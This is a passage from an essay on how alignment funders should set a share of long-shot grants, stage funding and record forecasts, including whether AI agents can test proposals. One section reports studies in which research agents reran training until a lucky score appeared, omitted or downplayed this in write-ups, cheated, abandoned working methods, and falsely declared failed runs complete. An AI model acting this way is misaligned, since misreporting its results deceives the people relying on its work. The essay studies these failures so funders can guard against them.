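Neglect alone doesn't justify funding theory. In the ten-grant example, a long shot with a 1% chance makes the portfolio worse even though nobody else is funding anything like it. The critics' case is stronger where experimental projects share a premise, and Open Philanthropy itself thought many current techniques would probably break down as AI improved. In 2025, that argument supported more spending on almost any kind of theory. Since the grant to Resolution, it mainly supports theory that doesn't depend on Resolution's approaches working.

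### What short timelines do to slow ideas

Many people in AI safety expect very advanced AI soon. Irving thinks superintelligence will most likely arrive within two to three years. Coefficient Giving says transformative AI may come within the next few years and has set up a team to plan for that case. Its other teams hedge across a range of possible arrival dates.

This makes slow research less attractive. Suppose each of the two long shots has a 5% chance of success but would take six years, while the ordinary grants finish in time to be useful. The long shots then share a second risk, because both could finish too late.

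| Chance that six years is soon enough | Chance of at least one useful success |
|---|---|
| 100% | 47.3% |
| 80% | 46.2% |
| 53% | 44.6% |
| 40% | 43.9% |

If the chance is below 53%, the funder would do better to keep the two ordinary grants.

On the other side, Open Philanthropy pointed out in 2025 that AI might take many years to become dangerously superhuman, or that society might decide to slow it down. Irving would like a slowdown now. Even a short pause could let companies use alignment methods that are too slow or expensive during a race.

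AI might also speed up the research. Irving expects theory to be easier to automate than experiments, because a computer can check a proof. Resolution cites AI's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, as a sign that models can now contribute to mathematics. But researchers must still decide which theorems are worth proving, and Resolution thinks models are worse at this than the best people. Resolution is not confident that automation will work in time.

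Automating safety research could make early theoretical work more valuable, since AI systems would need good questions and ways to catch their mistakes. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* warns that if people can't use AI for safety research, huge numbers of capable AIs could advance the technology while safety work depends on a few slow humans.

A slow research programme can also produce something useful early, such as evidence that a popular method will fail. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes had people debate physics problems before a judge who did not know the answers. A dishonest debater could win with an argument so complicated that neither side could find its flaw. Irving thinks the same problem could affect any method in which AI helps supervise stronger AI, and says nobody has a good solution. A company that learned this before relying on such a method would benefit even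 if the researchers never found a replacement.

Short timelines are therefore a much stronger reason to avoid slow ideas than unlikely ones. Some implausible ideas can be tested with a three-month experiment. The funder should ask separately how likely a project is to work and when it would first produce something that others could use. A theory that would take ten years to develop, with no useful results along the way, is now worth funding only if the research could plausibly be automated or there is a large chance that AI will develop slowly.

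### Set a share and revise it

A funder can set its share of long shots in five steps:

1. **Group grants by what would make them fail.** Include large grants from other funders. A small funder whose own ten grants look varied may still be adding to a premise that supports most of the field.
2. **Decide what a second success would be worth.** Compare it with the first, on the assumption that the first has already happened.
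3. **Estimate the chance of each long shot.** Write down the specific reasons for the estimate, then reduce it for the chance that the result arrives too late. Leave out any proposal that failed the harm check.
4. **Swap one grant at a time.** Replace the weakest ordinary grant with the best long shot, recalculate the portfolio's value, and stop when the next swap would lower it.
5. **Repeat with less favourable figures.** If the long shots help only under the most optimistic estimates, choose a smaller share.

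The table applies the fourth step to the ten-grant example, with independent long shots that cost the same as ordinary grants.

| Chance of each long shot | Best number in ten if only the first success counts | Best number in ten if each later success is worth a tenth of the first |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 2.9% | 2 | 0 |
| 5% | 5 | 3 |
| 10% | 9 or 10 | 9 or 10 |

With more grants, the answer depends even more on the second step. If thirty ordinary grants share the premise, their chance of producing at least one success is close to its 50% maximum. If only the first success counts, the best portfolio swaps 16 of the thirty for long shots, even when each long shot has just a 1% chance of success. But if later successes are worth a tenth as much as the first, the best portfolio has no long shots. No funder can estimate the value of a second success precisely enough to trust either answer.

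Most alignment funders can sensibly start by putting about a tenth of their money into long shots, provided they can find some that have specific reasons to expect success and would fail for different reasons than their other grants. In the ten-grant example, including one long shot gains 1.5 percentage points if its true chance of success is 5% and loses 0.8 points if it is 1%. A funder with good evidence for chances near 5% can increase the share to two or three tenths. If the value of its successes adds up, as it does for projects that find separate security flaws, the funder should support only long shots that are individually worth their cost, which may mean none.

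Open Philanthropy has handled similar uncertainty between causes by putting significant resources behind every worldview it finds highly plausible. It often funds each one until more money would achieve much less. A funder could do the same for rival premises about future AI, but an idea whose premise almost nobody finds plausible would still depend on the small share for long shots.

Most of the inputs are guesses:

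| Input | Figure in the example | Where a real figure would come from |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the shared premise is true | 50% | A guess, on which experts disagree |
| Chance that an ordinary grant succeeds if it is | 20% | Partly the funder's past grants, if it defined success beforehand |
| Chance of a long shot | 1% to 5% | A guess. Even the 2.9% depends on invented error rates for reviewers |
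| Whether projects would fail together | Long shots are independent | A judgement from reading the proposals |
| Value of a second success | None, or a tenth of the first | A guess, and often the most important one |
| Chance that slow work arrives in time | 40% to 100% | A forecast of AI progress |
| Cost | The same for every grant | The budgets, plus staff time |

Staff time can change the last line considerably. If a funder is shorter of staff time than of money, and a long shot takes twice as long to assess as an ordinary grant, each long shot takes the place of two ordinary grants. By the earlier table, two long shots would then need a 6.3% chance each.

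The funder should revisit the share once a year, and sooner if it learns something important about the shared premise. If the chance that the premise is true fell from 50% to 20%, each ordinary grant would have a 4% chance of success, and the two long shots would need only 0.7% each. If it rose to 90%, each ordinary grant would have an 18% chance, and the long shots would need 11.5% each. A large new grant elsewhere could also change the right share, as the grant to Resolution did for theory.

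A run of failures should change the share much less. Twenty independent long shots would all fail 36% of the time if each had a 5% chance of success, and 82% of the time if each had a 1% chance. Seeing all twenty fail would therefore only slightly more than double the odds that the true chance was 1% rather than 5%.

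## Set the terms of the grant and record the results

The pilot for the invented monitor was an example of staged funding. The funder makes a small first grant to test a doubtful step, ideally the one reviewers doubt most, and then decides whether to continue. Staging makes failures cheaper, but researchers who expect to lose their funding after one bad result may stop trying uncertain ideas.

### Test the doubtful step first

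Suppose a team asks for £500,000 to develop a way of training models to be honest. The method works only if honesty learned on short tasks carries over to long ones, and reviewers give that a 10% chance. If it does carry over, the rest of the project has a 20% chance of succeeding, so the proposal has a 2% chance overall. If success is worth £20 million, the expected value is £400,000, which is £100,000 less than the money would achieve elsewhere.

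Now suppose a £25,000 experiment can show whether honesty carries over. Nine times out of ten it doesn't, and the funder stops after losing £25,000. Otherwise the chance of success rises to 20%, and spending the £500,000 has an expected gain of £3.5 million. Before the experiment, the plan is worth

0.1 × £3.5 million − £25,000 = £325,000.

Real experiments make mistakes in both directions. The table shows how these mistakes affect the plan, if the funder continues after every pass.

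| Experiment | Passes if the step works | Passes if it does not | Chance of success after a pass | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 20% | £325,000 |
| Fairly accurate | 80% | 20% | 6.2% | £165,000 |
| Misses most working ideas | 40% | 5% | 9.4% | £92,500 |
| Too easy to pass | 95% | 70% | 2.6% | −£7,500 |

Funding an experiment is better than declining the proposal outright, even if the experiment would miss most ideas that work. But if the experiment is too easy to pass, funding it is slightly worse than declining, because the funder usually goes on to pay for the full project.

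The choice of step matters too. If the team instead tested something that already had a 90% chance of working, a pass would raise the overall chance only from 2% to 2.2%, still below the 2.5% needed to justify the £500,000. Teams have a reason to start with such steps because early success looks good in a progress report. The funder should therefore base the step on the reviewers' objections, agree with the team on what counts as a pass, and reserve the money for the second stage.

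The Long-Term Future Fund has done something similar with Alexander Turner. In the fund's report for January 2022 to April 2023 (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the grantmaker Oliver Habryka writes that he disagreed strongly with most of Turner's choices of research direction. The fund still gave Turner about $30,000 a year from 2020 to 2022. In 2023 it gave $115,411 to a team Turner led, then approved $220,000 for another year of his work. Habryka thought the results showed that his doubts had been at least partly wrong, and he ranked these grants among the fund's best recent ones. He was assessing grants he had recommended himself, but few grantmakers say so plainly that a grantee changed their mind.

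### Why Howard Hughes tolerates early failure

The best-known evidence for patience comes from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a US nonprofit that funds biomedical scientists. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared its investigators with similarly accomplished scientists who relied on NIH grants. The two funders offered very different terms:

| | Howard Hughes | Standard NIH grant |
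|---|---|---|
| What it supports | A person, who can change direction | A project with agreed deliverables |
| Length | Usually five years, and typically renewed at least once | Three to five years |
| Evidence for renewal | The scientist's five best papers and a short plan | A long list of accomplishments |
| Attitude to early failure | Lenient at the first review | Unforgiving |

Howard Hughes also gave two years of reduced funding to scientists whose appointments it did not renew, so they had time to find other support without closing their laboratories. It ended 15.5% of appointments at the first review and 28.3% of the remainder at the second, so about two in five scientists had lost their appointments by the second review. A scientist's recent achievements clearly affected the second decision but not the first.

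Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 investigators whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes in the same fields. They measured how each group's output changed, giving more weight to prize winners who resembled the investigators in career age, type of laboratory, NIH funding, earlier highly cited papers and other features. They dropped 49 people who had no good match.

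Appointment as a Howard Hughes investigator was associated with 39% more papers overall and 97% more papers in the top 1% by citations. It was also associated with 35% more flops, meaning papers that did worse than anything the investigator had published before the appointment. Azoulay and colleagues take the flops as a sign that the investigators made riskier bets. But the investigators published more papers overall, so the share that flopped may hardly have changed. The share that reached the top 1% rose by roughly 40%, which is better evidence for the programme.

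It is less clear that the lenient terms caused the difference. Howard Hughes also gave its scientists generous budgets, and they did not publish more papers per dollar than NIH grantees. Its selection panels may have picked people who were about to do bold work anyway. The scientists were also exceptional, so the same terms might do less for an average applicant.

### When to stop and when to wait

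For the first three years, the Howard Hughes investigators did no better than the comparison group. Their advantage appeared only after four or five years, so a funder that judged them at two years would have seen no benefit. Azoulay and colleagues draw on a theory by Manso in which a funder encourages exploration by promising to continue after poor early results, even when stopping would look sensible at the time. Staged funding instead makes later money depend on early results.

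A funder can end work on an idea but keep paying the researcher. For example, a team with two years of salary could run a three-month experiment, drop the idea if the experiment fails, and spend the remaining time on another. This only works if the team has other ideas worth trying, so it suits people with a good record better than unknown applicants with a single proposal.

Early stopping suits alignment projects in which one quick experiment can settle a question the rest of the work depends on, as in the honesty example. Patience suits a group that is still working out which questions to ask, such as theorists studying why models generalise as they do, because one failed approach is weak evidence about whether their next will work. Patience also makes sense when the doubtful step is slow to test. Mario Capecchi needed four years to obtain strong evidence for gene targeting, and he expected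 his NIH funding to end if he failed.

The people who decide whether to continue a grant may also penalise risk, as the NIH's renewal panels apparently did in the study by Azoulay and Greenblatt. For an experiment, agreeing on the pass mark beforehand helps prevent this. For a longer grant, the first reviewers can check whether the researchers tried something uncertain and abandoned it when the evidence went against it.

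*NIH Peer Review* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2012) proposed ten-year exploration grants with a review after five years. Ten years is too long for most alignment work if advanced AI may arrive much sooner, but a three-year grant with a lenient review after 18 months would follow the same principle. *Scientific risk-taking and grant funding* (Azoulay, 2023) proposed testing such terms by choosing some NIH grantees at random and either extending their grants by one to five years or excusing them from yearly progress reports. An alignment funder could run the same test on grants it has already decided to make, and see within a year or two whether the grantees with more freedom choose bolder work.

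### What AI agents change about the price

AI agents can now run some first tests very cheaply. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and leaking private information. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tested each for about 30 minutes on a single GPU, and learned from each other's scores.

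The best methods reduced all ten faults, both on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven faults for which the researchers made proposals. That comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts.

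A funder needs agents to test somebody else's idea, and Chen and colleagues tried something close to that. In 30 runs, an agent started from a researcher's written idea, filled in the missing details and measured the result. The researchers received $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees. At the agent's rate, 48 hours of work costs about $190, plus the GPU.

But agents in those runs could switch to a different method if it clearly did better. If a funder allowed this, an agent might get a good score without testing the applicant's idea. The risk is greatest for unusual proposals, because agents tend to return to standard methods. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods they proposed used the same basic approach. The funder should tell the agent to keep the central idea fixed, and should let the applicant check the code.

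### Agents that gave up or overstated their results

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a less encouraging experiment, in which Epoch AI gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

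Both models reran nearly identical training until one run scored better by luck. Fable 5's write-up mentioned this only in passing, and Sol's left it out. Rerunning can easily mislead a funder, because a useless method with a 5% chance of passing a test by luck has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten tries. Most of the cheating that Chen and colleagues caught was of this kind, although they found cheating in only 2.4% of 1,601 attempts.

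Agents can also reject ideas that work. A newer model, Fable 5.1, had apparently memorised the human paper and tried to implement its method, but gave up after several negative experiments, even though the paper had shown that the method worked. A funder that relied on such an agent would have declined a good proposal.

Other studies found similar problems. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), which covers ten models in a single coding tool, describes a study in which 641 of 849 failed runs (75.5%) ended with a message that the work was complete. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer the questions behind two unpublished papers. They completed all the engineering but made little progress on the questions, and the papers' authors rejected both results. The study lists poor recovery from dead ends among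 the causes.

A funder should give AI agents a narrow experiment and fix the number of runs beforehand. Someone else should try to reproduce any positive result on new data, and the applicant should have one chance to find a fault in a negative one. If these checks take a researcher eight hours at $150 an hour, they cost $1,200, far more than running the agent.

In the honesty example, the experiment's accuracy matters more than its price. Cutting the price from £25,000 to £2,000 raises the plan's value by £23,000, while replacing a perfect experiment with a fairly accurate one lowers it by £160,000. The lower price mainly lets the funder test more proposals. At £2,000 each, the funder could test all 101 proposals on a shortlist like the Alignment Project's for about £200,000, if they were all testable.

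These limits may not last. METR, which evaluates AI models, reports that the relevant abilities are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). A funder should therefore test its agents on a few ideas with known results before each funding round.

### Proposals that agents cannot test

Many of the most important alignment proposals cannot be tested this way. Chen and colleagues could work only on faults that existing benchmarks or automated audits can measure. They point out that some faults may be too rare to measure, or may appear only when an AI has worked on its own for days. Researchers also cannot run half-hour experiments on models that do not exist yet.

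Some research also has no clear test of success. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that important parts of alignment research depend on judgements that people find hard to check, and that agents could therefore produce convincing work with errors nobody notices. If an agent reports favourably on such a proposal, the funder could become more confident without being better informed.

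For these proposals, the small first grant should pay for something people can examine. A theorist might spend three months proving the result in the simplest case or looking for a counterexample. An AI agent can help search for counterexamples, and a computer can check a formal proof. Reviewers must still judge whether the theorem would make a real system safer.

### Record forecasts and outcomes

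The funder can use the same grants to learn how good its reviewers are, if it starts before the results arrive:

1. Each reviewer privately records the chance that the doubtful step will work and the chance that the whole project will become a hit, with a date for each.
2. The funder writes down what would count as a hit. For the honesty project, it might be that a leading AI company uses the method by the end of 2029 and an independent test shows a large fall in deception. Somebody with no stake in the grant should make the final judgement.
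3. Once a year, the funder checks what became of the proposals it declined, including whether they found other money and how far the idea changed. Most applicants will probably answer, as they did in the French follow-up of hospital proposals.
4. The funder picks a few declined proposals at random and pays for them, with the same exclusions as in a lottery for implausible proposals. The people who judge the results should not know which grants came from the draw.

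Azoulay and colleagues argue that choosing a measure of success in advance matters more than which measure the funder chooses. In alignment, which measure the funder chooses also matters a good deal, because citations are a poor guide to success there.

Forecasts about the doubtful step will be more useful at first than forecasts about hits, because doubtful steps succeed more often and their outcomes are known sooner. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. In the earlier example with 1,000 proposals and 50 successes, someone who always said 5% would score 0.0475, and someone who used the reviewers' verdicts perfectly, saying 2.9% or 9.5%, would score 0.0466. It would take a very long record to tell the two forecasters apart.

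### What funders' own records show

Open Philanthropy first made numerical predictions about its grants in early 2016, according to its *Internal Forecasts*. By March 2022, its staff had made 2,850 predictions across all its causes, not just AI (Prieto 2022, *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*). Of the 1,345 that were due, staff had scored 743 as true or false.

The average Brier score was 0.217, a little better than the 0.25 that someone would get by always saying 50%. Staff were fairly well calibrated, meaning that events they gave a 60% chance, for example, happened about 60% of the time. They were much worse at telling which events would happen. Prieto notes that they made most forecasts in seconds or minutes.

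The most extreme forecasts matter most for long shots. Events that staff gave a 10% chance or less happened 12% of the time, compared with an average forecast of 6%. Events they gave more than a 90% chance happened only slightly more than half the time, though there were just eight of these. A funder can't conclude from this that its long shots will succeed twice as often as it expects, because many of the predictions concerned hiring, milestones or renewals, not whether research would prove valuable. The staff member who made a prediction also usually scored it, and may have given ambiguous cases the benefit of the doubt.

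Forecasts about grants often take a long time to score. GiveWell, which recommends charities mainly in global health, made 660 grant forecasts between 2021 and 2023, and had results for 198 of them when it first reviewed them as a group.

In a rougher review of the Long-Term Future Fund's grants, an outsider searched online for the results of 23 grants from 2018 and 2019, and judged that 11 had done at least as well as expected and six had done worse. There was too little public information to judge the other six, which received 36% of the money. These figures depend on one person's expectations, and a grant can meet expectations without becoming a hit.

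The fund's managers have also looked back at individual grants. Linch recommended $200,000 to start Manifold Markets, a forecasting platform, and later thought it was going well. By June 2023 Linch had become less sure of the grant's value, although the team was performing at or above expectations. Defining success at the start would have made the grant easier to judge. Bergal and colleagues calculate that 28% of the grants the fund made earlier in 2022 would not have met the higher bar it adopted later that year. The fund raised the bar because money had become scarcer, so the 28% is not a failure rate.

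### Why one funder's results are not enough

Suppose a funder wants to know whether proposals that reviewers call implausible have a hit rate of 3% while others have a rate of 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of grants it needs in each group is about

7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

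For 3% and 5%, this comes to about 1,500 grants in each group. At £450,000 each, the 3,000 grants would cost £1.35 billion. The Long-Term Future Fund paid out 327 mostly small grants in the 16 months its report covers. At that pace, it would need about 12 years to make 3,000 grants, plus the time it takes for the results to come in.

Larger differences are easier to detect:

| What the funder compares | Rates in the two groups | Grants needed in each group |
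|---|---|---|
| Hits | 3% and 5% | 1,500 |
| Hits | 1% and 5% | 280 |
| Hits | 2.9% and 9.5% | 210 |
| Whether the doubtful step works | 30% and 50% | 90 |

A single funder can still estimate roughly how many hits its reviewers miss by making a few random grants. If 0.2%, 2% or 8% of its declined proposals would have become hits, as in the earlier illustration, funding 20 of them, chosen at random, would give it a 4%, 33% or 81% chance of seeing at least one. One hit would be a strong sign that reviewers were missing a lot. No hits would make the 8% figure less likely but would not show whether the rate was 0.2% or 2%. At full price the 20 grants would cost £9 million, so most funders would need to spread them over several years or pay in stages. Paying in stages would stop some projects that might have succeeded.

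Funders can learn more about hits by pooling their results. If 13 funders each made 20 random grants a year, they would reach 1,500 in just under six years. They would need to define hits and record objections in the same way, and count a project only once if several of them supported it. Since funders attract different applicants, they should compare the two groups within each funder before combining the results.

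Measuring early progress saves time, but it does not necessarily reduce the number of grants needed to compare two groups. Suppose 90% of eventual hits pass an early milestone, and so do 30% of other projects. Groups with hit rates of 3% and 5% would then have pass rates of 31.8% and 33%, and the funder would need about 24,000 grants in each group to detect the difference. The 90 grants in the table are enough only because the two groups differ much more on the step that reviewers doubt. That comparison tests whether reviewers are right about the step, not whether the groups have different hit rates.

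Funders should use early results to check reviewers' specific doubts and pooled long-term results to estimate hit rates. For both, funders need to agree before the next round on a shared form that includes reviewers' forecasts, because reviewers can't forecast honestly once they know how a project turned out.
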